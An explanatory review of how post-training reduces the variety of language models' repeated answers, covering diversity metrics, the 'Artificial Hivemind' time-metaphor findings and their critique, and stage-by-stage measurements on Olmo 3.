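# Low sample diversity in post-trained language models: consequences for red-teaming, synthetic data and simulated surveys

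## What is sample diversity, and who depends on it?

Sample diversity is how much a language model's repeated answers to the same prompt differ from one another. Assistants, which are language models trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like, usually give less varied answers than the untuned models they were built from. A user who wants one good answer rarely notices, but the loss matters to people who need many answers to cover a range: testers searching for another model's failures, developers producing training data, and social scientists giving questionnaires to a model in place of people.

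### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this step to produce a complete answer. After "Time is a", for example, it might give "river" a high probability and "thief" a lower one. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the possible results as a tree in which every branch is a token. Each sampled answer is one path through the tree, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities along that path.

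Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens when it samples. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose "river" has a probability of 90% and "thief" 10%. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same, at 2 they become 75% and 25%, and at 0.5 they become about 99% and 1%. Near zero the model gives "river" almost every time. A higher temperature can make a less likely token come up more often, but it cannot make that token the most likely, because the order of the tokens never changes.

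### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only to predict text. It continues a document and does not follow instructions, so a researcher who wants a metaphor has to write the opening of a text that would contain one. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 continuations. The comparisons were varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. But when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of the continuations compared time to a river.

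Post-training consists of the later training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) go through three of these stages in a common order. Researchers often use these models because their developers publish a copy of the model after each stage.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want. The model then responds to plain instructions such as "Write a metaphor about time". Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on roughly a thousand such pairs, which in one run included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. The resulting model did not adopt that metaphor, and 48% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river.

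Next comes preference training, in which people or another model mark the better of two answers to a prompt (two metaphors for time, say). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, commonly the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the marked pairs without a separate reward model.

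The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward comes from checking the answer, rather than from a prediction of what people like, as in RLHF. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the model is rewarded on a maths problem only if its answer is correct. A metaphor about time can't be checked this way, but the training still changes the network that writes it. Fortier and colleagues found that answers to 100 open-ended prompts were already strikingly similar after SFT, and that the two later stages made them only modestly more so.

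In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave the time prompt to fifteen current models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, fifty times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's probability concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer even though others would be acceptable.

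### Within a prompt, across prompts, between models

The term "sample diversity", without further qualification, refers to variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. A model that always gave one metaphor for time and a different one for hope would show variety across prompts but none within a prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured the two kinds of variety separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For variety within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For variety across prompts, they scored the first answers to all the prompts as a single set. Compared with SFT alone, RLHF cut variety within a prompt substantially and variety across prompts by less.

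Cross-model homogeneity is similarity between the answers of different models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a single model repeating itself and reports both, though either can occur without the other. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each in most cases. Asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times. Few other models chose gouda, so Claude Fable 5 added variety to the group despite having none of its own on that prompt. More commonly, the models agreed with each other, as they did on trees, where "oak" made up 95% of all answers. Consulting a second and third assistant adds little in such a case.

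Variety within a single answer can also mislead readers about sample diversity. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) distinguishes variation across repeated answers from a range of viewpoints within one answer, and notes that current models tend towards the latter. In the time experiment, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from. A person who reads one of these answers sees a range, but the next sample may offer the same metaphors.

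### The best answer and the distribution

Some tasks depend on the quality of a whole set of answers rather than any single answer. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, though 7 was their most common reply. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the post-trained versions were roughly ten times worse, or more, and Meta's own assistant version gave 7 most of the time. A reply of 7 is not a mistake on its own, so the error exists only in the set of replies.

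Post-training can make an assistant better at giving one answer but worse at giving many different ones. It shifts probability towards the answers that its examples, judges and checks favour, which leaves less for everything else. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured both effects on stories written by Olmo 3. A judging model chose the fully post-trained models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the number of effectively distinct stories in 16 samples per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

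The same trade-off appears in mathematics, where scoring does not depend on taste. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned for too long. The over-trained model scored slightly higher on a maths test with one attempt per problem, 15.8% against 15.2%. With several attempts, the moderately fine-tuned model did better, scoring 30.5% against 27.0%.

Post-training makes the default answer look better in every conversation, but the missing variety shows up only across a large collection of outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview by the writer Gwern, gives this as a reason low diversity persists.

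A model should often give the same answer every time. "What is the capital of France?" has one answer, and a model that varied it would be making errors. Developers also want a model to decline a dangerous request every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that for problems with a verifiable solution, the result should be consistent, though variation in the method may still help. A single question can call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain, the model should keep the facts about drug interactions fixed while offering a wide range of treatments.

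### What concentration costs

The cost of concentration can be calculated. Suppose that answers to a prompt fall into distinct kinds, that kind i has probability pᵢ, and that someone draws n answers independently. The chance that a single draw misses kind i is 1 − pᵢ, so the chance that all n draws miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is one minus that figure. Adding up over the kinds gives the average number of kinds found:

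expected number of kinds found = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If a model can give ten kinds of answer to a prompt and all are equally likely, 50 samples will contain 9.95 of them on average. If one kind instead has a 91% probability and the other nine have 1% each, the average falls to about 4.6, and each rare kind has a 60% chance of not appearing in the 50 samples.

| Probabilities of the ten kinds | Effective number | Found in 10 draws | Found in 50 draws | Found in 500 draws |
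|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 10 | 6.5 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| One at 91%, nine at 1% | 1.65 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.9 |

The concentrated source needs about 500 draws to do what the even source does in 50. Drawing more samples is therefore an inefficient remedy, and it doesn't work at all for any kind whose probability has fallen to nearly zero.

The effective number in the table describes the distribution and does not depend on the number of draws. It is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. The formula is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ). For the concentrated source it is 1.65, so although the source has ten kinds, its answers are more predictable than those of a source with two equally common kinds. Parikh used the same quantity to compare models with people. Across 14 categories, counting only each model's most frequent answer,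 the effective number was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

All of this assumes that someone has sorted the answers into kinds. That is easy for one-word replies but much harder for stories, where the choice of metric matters a lot.

### Who needs the range

Automated red-teaming uses one model to write test inputs meant to make another model fail, so that developers can fix the failures. The samples should cover the different kinds of input that could cause a failure, including those that hostile users will find after release. The proportions of each kind matter little, since one successful attack of a given kind is enough to reveal the weakness. Roughly speaking, a tester wants to find as many kinds as possible. Rare kinds deserve particular attention because, as Rios-Sialer notes, uncommon patterns can expose security vulnerabilities. Kirk and colleagues name red-teaming as a task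 that requires varied outputs, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that built diversity scores into training to widen the coverage of test cases.

Synthetic data are training or test examples written by a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists several ways models help produce them, including inventing new prompts, writing answers and judging which answer is better. The data need to cover the tasks, facts and styles that the trained model will meet in use. One example of each kind may not be enough. In a training set of about a thousand examples, Fortier and colleagues had to repeat an implausible metaphor for time five to seven times before the model began to reproduce it. Rare facts and styles may also become rarer when models train repeatedly on their own output. Lambert considers this largely avoidable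 if developers mix in human data, use several source models, and remove duplicates and poor examples.

Simulated surveys have the strictest diversity requirement, because the model's answers must match the proportions of views in a real population, such as the adults of a country. In silicon sampling, a researcher asks a model to answer a questionnaire as many described people would, and treats the answers as a sample. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* ties the method's validity to how well a model captures the diversity of a mixed group of individuals. A researcher can also skip repeated sampling and ask the model to state what share of people would choose each option, which gives a verbalized distribution. With either method, a view that 2% of people hold should have a share of about 2%, and giving it 20% would be as much an error as leaving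 it out.

More variety is therefore not always better. When American undergraduates had to name a country, 66% named the United States first. The models in Parikh's census named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The models' answers to that question were more varied than the students' and poorly predicted what the students would say.

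## How is diversity measured, and when does a score show real collapse?

Before computing a diversity score, a researcher has to decide which differences between answers matter. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of the properties that the word "diversity" covers. Variety is the number of kinds of answer, balance is how evenly the answers are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ from one another. A set of metaphors that compares time to a river, a stream and a tide has more variety than a set that uses only a river and a thief, but less disparity.

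### Word sequences and embeddings

The simplest measures compare wording. A researcher divides the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" use different images but score 0.67, because only four of their six two-word sequences are distinct. "Time is a river" and "time flows past like water" score 1 because all seven are distinct, even though both compare time to flowing water.

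To compare meaning instead, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and averaging that distance over every pair of answers gives the mean pairwise distance, which Su and colleagues describe as the most commonly used embedding measure.

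A model's outputs can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model with stories from its fully post-trained version. The number of distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected from random drawing, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean pairwise distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who measured only the wording would have reported a gain in diversity.

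Very different sets of answers can have the same average pairwise similarity. Suppose nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth has nothing in common with them. Of the 45 pairs, 36 have a similarity of 1 and nine have a similarity of 0, so the mean is 0.8. Ten mild rewordings of one idea, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other, have the same mean. The average also changes less as variety grows. With two equally common and completely different kinds of answer, a random pair differs half the time. With four kinds it differs 75% of the time and with eight 87.5%, so each doubling adds less to the score.

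Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items in which only the variety, the balance or the disparity changed. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the correct order. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its average correlation with the correct order was roughly half as high on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy, which is computed from a network linking the texts, was the best measure overall. No measure responded to just one of the three properties.

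The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance captured variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. These tests used thousands of sentences on dozens of topics, so they are only indirect evidence of how the measures behave on 16 or 50 answers to one prompt.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the effective number to answers that nobody has sorted into kinds. The researcher fills a square table K with the similarity of every answer to every other, divides it by the number of answers n, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result. These are numbers that describe how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to one, so they can replace the probabilities in the effective-number formula:

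Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the answers have nothing in common (both eigenvalues are 0.5) and 1 if they are identical (the eigenvalues are 1 and 0). A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 1.75, and 0.8 gives 1.38. When every pair of answers is either identical or completely different, the score equals the effective number exactly.

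The Vendi score does distinguish the two sets of ten answers described above. The set with nine identical answers and one outlier scores 1.4, while the ten rewordings score 2.4 because small differences among many answers add up. Readers might expect the opposite order. Whether the rewordings really are more diverse depends on what a similarity of 0.8 means, which the formula does not determine.

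### Contradictions and labelled ideas

Another approach measures disagreement, using a classifier to judge whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues applied this to questions about contested values. On these questions, the embedding distance between answers was 78% lower for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 than for the base model, yet its contradiction score stayed above 1, meaning that contradictions outweighed agreement. They could not tell whether the model was expressing a real range of positions or was incoherent.

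Mistakes can raise the score too. The same model's contradiction score on grade-school maths problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when it had to answer without reasoning first, because it gave a wider range of wrong answers. The measure is also of little use for metaphors, since "time is a river" does not contradict "time is a thief".

The most direct method is to have a reader label the idea in each answer and count the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for metaphors about time, using Claude Fable 5 to record what each answer compared time to. As a check, a second copy of the model labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the first copy's labels, and the two agreed every time on whether each one contained a river.

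Labels are easy to inspect, but someone has to decide how specific they should be. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower the effective number, and splitting "river" into several kinds would raise it. A finding that one image dominates is therefore more reliable than any exact count of images.

### Counting only acceptable answers

Random strings of letters would look diverse on many of these measures. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts differences only among answers that meet a quality standard. One test used 108 programming prompts. Each prompt described an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result.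 Two valid programs counted as the same if their results matched on every test input.

The simplest form of the measure is the number of different valid programs divided by the total number written. Suppose a base model and a post-trained model each write 32 programs. The base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, and the post-trained model writes 30 valid programs of 12 different kinds. The base model scores 0.25 and the post-trained model scores 0.375, even though only the post-trained model repeats valid programs.

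Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training scored 2.3 standard deviations below their base models on embedding distance but 1.3 standard deviations above them on diversity among valid programs. Among the valid programs alone, however, models with preference training repeated themselves more than models with only SFT.

Post-training increased the number of different usable programs that a developer gets when paying for a fixed number of samples. But preference training made the usable programs more repetitive, which is the relevant measure for someone studying mode collapse.

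Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss of diversity remained when they compared only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was real narrowing. On a set of basic Python problems, only 38% remained, and much of the apparent loss came from the model making fewer mistakes.

A quality filter is useful only if it judges quality well. For stories, Shypula and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and found that model judges matched people less well when the answers were of similar quality. A model judge may also reject good answers because they are unusual. In a simulated survey, unpopular opinions are valid answers, and filtering them out would create the loss of diversity that the researcher is trying to measure.

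### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues measured repetition on the kinds of requests people really make. They started with 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o identified 26,070 of these as open-ended, meaning they had many acceptable answers, and the researchers chose 100 of those for testing. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1, drawing only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. This restriction is common, but it excludes some rare answers from the measurement.

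For each model and prompt, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Their baseline was random pairs of answers to different prompts, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In another test, Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answers.

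Their best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of the answers to two dimensions, plotted them, and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They concluded that models converge on the same ideas even when the wording differs.

### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues, who obtained answers from 43 of the original models, argue that random pairs are too easy a comparison. A random pair can be a blurb for an invented religion and an essay about extra oxygen in the air, which share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them. It is better to compare answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

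They used two methods to find pairs of answers with different ideas. For 50 prompts, they clustered the embeddings and compared answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by main idea. The typical similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, far above the 0.11 for answers to different prompts.

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
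|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| One model's answers, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well similarity distinguishes pairs of answers that share an idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each kind, the pair that shares an idea has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

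Some of the original effect remains. The original pairs passed the 0.8 threshold 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs found by clustering, and 3.1 times as often as those found by the language model. These ratios are approximate, partly because the 61% comes from a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety, and repetition was at least as high under the ordinary settings. Jiang and colleagues also appear to have averaged the similarities for each prompt before counting, which would make the 61% a share of prompts rather than of pairs.

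The stricter comparison could also be too strict, because all its answers came from models. If models share a style that people don't, that style raises the similarity between answers with different ideas and makes the remaining effect look smaller.

The finding about eight models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, a random 50 of the 1,250 would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between 22 and one, and nobody has measured the figure for 25 truly different writers.

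### One river and many small streams

The labels give a clearer picture of the time metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers from 15 newer models, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Rarer images included a glacier and a candle. The shares total more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.

The 2,150 answers from the original models were even more concentrated. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, in only 3.3%.

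The two clusters were largely a product of the plot, which reduced the original embeddings to two dimensions and kept less than a fifth of their variation. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings found 4, 5 and 42 clusters at their standard settings, and two of the methods found exactly two when the settings were made deliberately coarse. That range is a good reason not to trust any particular number of clusters. The labels show one dominant image, with no other nearly as common.

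Most of the rare images come from lists of several metaphors, which only five of the 15 models gave. Of the 37 images in the new answers, 26 appeared only in these lists. Counting only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor lowers the effective number of images from 6.2 to 1.9 and raises the river's share to 85%. The rarer images still matter because a model that can produce them might be made to do so more often, and rewording the prompt did raise measured diversity.

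Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. For each of 12 topics, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea of each answer in samples of 100. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature.

The evidence therefore supports concentration, very strongly on this prompt, but not the claim of two clusters. These measurements also don't show that models are less varied than people, because they include no human answers to the same prompts. People asked for a metaphor for time might also often choose a river, a comparison that goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to find out, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

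### Comparing models with people

Comparing model answers with human answers on the same measure avoids the need for a fixed threshold. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines generative monoculture as a model's answers varying less than the human-written source material for the same task, on a chosen attribute such as sentiment or topic.

One study took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each, and had models write up to ten reviews per book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative, and the study counted the books whose reviews were all positive. The share was 2.8% for human reviewers, 5.9% for the base version of Meta's Llama 2, 44.7% for Vicuna (a version with SFT), and 82.1% for Meta's own chat version (trained with RLHF). With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews.

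These figures support a conclusion of real collapse. Similarity scores alone could not, because a high average could have come from a shared review format. The base model was close to the human reviewers, so the task itself does not force reviews to agree. The comparison also shows that the missing reviews were negative ones of books that divided their readers.

Wu and colleagues found that narrowing can also be an improvement. They compared human and model solutions to 100 easy problems from a programming competition site, measuring variety only among the correct ones. The models' solutions used a narrower range of algorithms and shared much more code. But the models were more than twice as accurate as the human programmers, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Losing slow or incorrect programs doesn't hurt users, although programmers who all rely on the same solution may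 also share its security flaws.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Wu and colleagues used Goodreads because models had probably trained on it, though this was an informed guess because developers rarely disclose their training data. They also kept only reviews of 300 to 700 words. People who write that much about books they chose to read are not typical readers, let alone typical adults. Their reviews are a reasonable baseline for a model meant to write book reviews, but a researcher simulating a survey needs answers from the population the survey is about.

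## How much diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Researchers first blamed RLHF for the loss of diversity, partly because they wrongly believed that OpenAI had used it to train text-davinci-002, an early model that followed instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a forum post by a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that when asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that the question had no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, came much closer to an even spread, with a slight preference for 42.

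The post's original title attributed this behaviour to RLHF. Several people told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and janus changed the title but stood by the observations. In March 2023 other researchers at Conjecture ran similar tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Its answers did not settle on 97, and across four prompts for random numbers the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the post-trained models. The researchers knew of no strong reason to blame RLHF more than fine-tuning.

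Both posts relied on a few prompts, and the reply mainly measured how uncertain each model was about its next token. A model can be uncertain about every word and still give every story the same ending. The original post includes an example from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, of a model trained so heavily to write positive text that it turned every story into a description of a wedding party. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) measured variety in single tokens and in finished outputs separately, after each stage of a controlled training process. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so the stage that seems responsible for lost diversity depends partly on the measure.

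Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different kinds of author. Comparisons like this cannot show which training stage caused the decline when the developer says little about how it trained each version.

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by training models themselves. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then applied RLHF with a KL penalty. RLHF reduced the variety of the model's outputs but helped it handle kinds of text it had not trained on. However, the baseline was the SFT model, so the comparison does not show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

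West and Potts compared post-trained models with base models on generating random numbers and on games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which a predictable player loses. The post-trained models became almost fully predictable in some situations. Models that scored better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Researchers need the base model and a copy saved after each stage to measure how much diversity each stage removes. Karouzos and colleagues had these for Olmo 3 and compared 13 versions, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, programming, maths, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task, and calculated the mean pairwise distance between the answers' embeddings. If a model reasoned before answering, they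 compared only its final answers.

The versions belong to three training lines. Models in the Think line learn to reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

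| Training line and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, four open-ended tasks | −56 | −10 | −2 | 32% |
| Instruct, the other 11 tasks | −31 | −28 | −6 | 35% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The middle columns give the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The two rows for groups of tasks are averages of the per-task results from Karouzos and colleagues.

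The Think and Instruct models both kept roughly a third of the base model's diversity. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 completely different answers, and 16 from either final model were as diverse as about 1.8.

Nearly all of the Think line's diversity loss happened at SFT, where it ranged from 45% on a test of precise instructions to 80% on short news summaries. DPO then removed little more, and reinforcement learning restored a small amount.

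The Instruct line's 38% loss at SFT is relative to the base model, but its developers started from the Think model after SFT. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and training on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The study therefore cannot show how much diversity the same data would have removed from the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues credit the wider range of sources for this recovery and advise developers not to rely on one or two teacher models. The advice is reasonable, but the experiment changed more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Any retraining might also have restored some diversity to a model whose outputs had become very narrow.

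The Instruct averages also combine two patterns. On general instructions, stories, contested values and real user requests, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed only another 10%. So even in the Instruct line, most of the loss for brainstorming or fiction came before preference training. On the other tasks, SFT and DPO removed similar amounts. DPO's large average effect comes mostly from summaries, maths, predicting what a program will do, and questions about common misconceptions.

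How much a stage changes diversity also depends on how much diversity the earlier stages left. On grade-school maths problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

### Is reinforcement learning harmless?

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little damage without SFT and DPO, because many of the 15 tasks had little to do with the rewards in that training. On stories, for example, the RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's diversity, but the training had barely changed how they wrote stories, since a judging model preferred theirs to the base model's only about half the time.

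On general instructions, however, the RL-Zero version trained with a general reward kept only 49% of the base model's diversity, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce a model's diversity even without SFT. The RL-Zero models were also much less reliable than the fully trained ones, solving 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

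### Reasoning and temperature

Writing out reasoning before each answer could itself make answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section so that they answered immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task. That is right or nearly right for most tasks, but in their own results the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. On one set of news articles, the mean distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, not far below the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may be of little use.

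The size of the loss is less certain because the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A low temperature removes more variety from a model that already puts most of its probability on a few outputs, so it could exaggerate the gap between base and post-trained models. Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model at its recommended temperature of 1 and found that using 0.6 had lowered its diversity by about 11%. This is small compared with a 62% loss, but they did not report the same check for the post-trained models.

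All the results come from one family of models at one size. Results from other models give some support to the finding that most of the diversity loss on open-ended tasks occurs by the end of SFT, but the exact percentages may differ between models.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. For the Instruct model on grade-school maths, the mean distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078. Among right answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074. The second drop is about 65% of the first, so roughly that share of the loss came from right answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

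Karouzos and colleagues report shares of 57% to 64% for their three maths tasks and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their percentages are best read as rough estimates. The base model solved few of the HumanEval problems, so there were few correct answers to compare. The 38% mentioned earlier for basic Python problems is also uncertain, because their published averages imply about 62% for the Instruct model.

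When a model's correct answers vary less, it gains less from sampling several answers and taking the most frequent, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples per problem, this method raised the base model's score on grade-school maths from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 percentage points for Think, which was already right 93% of the time.

That comparison is unfair because Think had less room to improve. A fairer one is between the RL-Zero model trained on maths and Think without its reasoning, which each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and taking the most frequent answer raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

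*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious problem. During SFT on reasoning tasks, accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of at least one success in several attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. Olmo 3 Think did not show this loss. Given 16 attempts, it solved at least as many of the maths problems as its base model, and on geometry it solved 60% compared with 50%. Its answers were more alike than the base model's, but enough of them were correct to offset the lower diversity.

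### Does SFT create the narrowness or reveal it?

Karouzos and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the post-training data. Fortier and colleagues argue that the base model already tends towards a few answers, and that SFT reveals and strengthens this tendency.

They first measured similarity after each stage for two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1. Each model gave 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind work. For the 7B Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.79 after SFT, 0.82 after DPO and 0.83 after the final stage. For the 8B Tülu model, it was 0.71, 0.80 and 0.81 at the same points.

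Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest, which fits Olmo better than Tülu. In the 8B Tülu model, DPO cut the average distance between answers by about a third, from 0.29 after SFT to 0.20. The comparison has no figure for the base models, so it cannot show how much SFT changed diversity.

Prompts that produced the most repetitive answers after SFT were almost always the most repetitive after DPO and reinforcement learning too. When prompts were ranked by repetitiveness, the rank correlations from one stage to the next were between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

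### The metaphor experiment

To test what SFT can add, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary question-and-answer examples and 30 examples of metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the images they expected the model to use most. The model still developed favourites, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied.

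They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. When it was the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%. In another run they added food metaphors that the model had never produced, such as hope as ice cream eaten after a breakup. None of these became established in the model's answers. Fortier and colleagues concluded that SFT can strengthen an existing preference but cannot introduce a new one.

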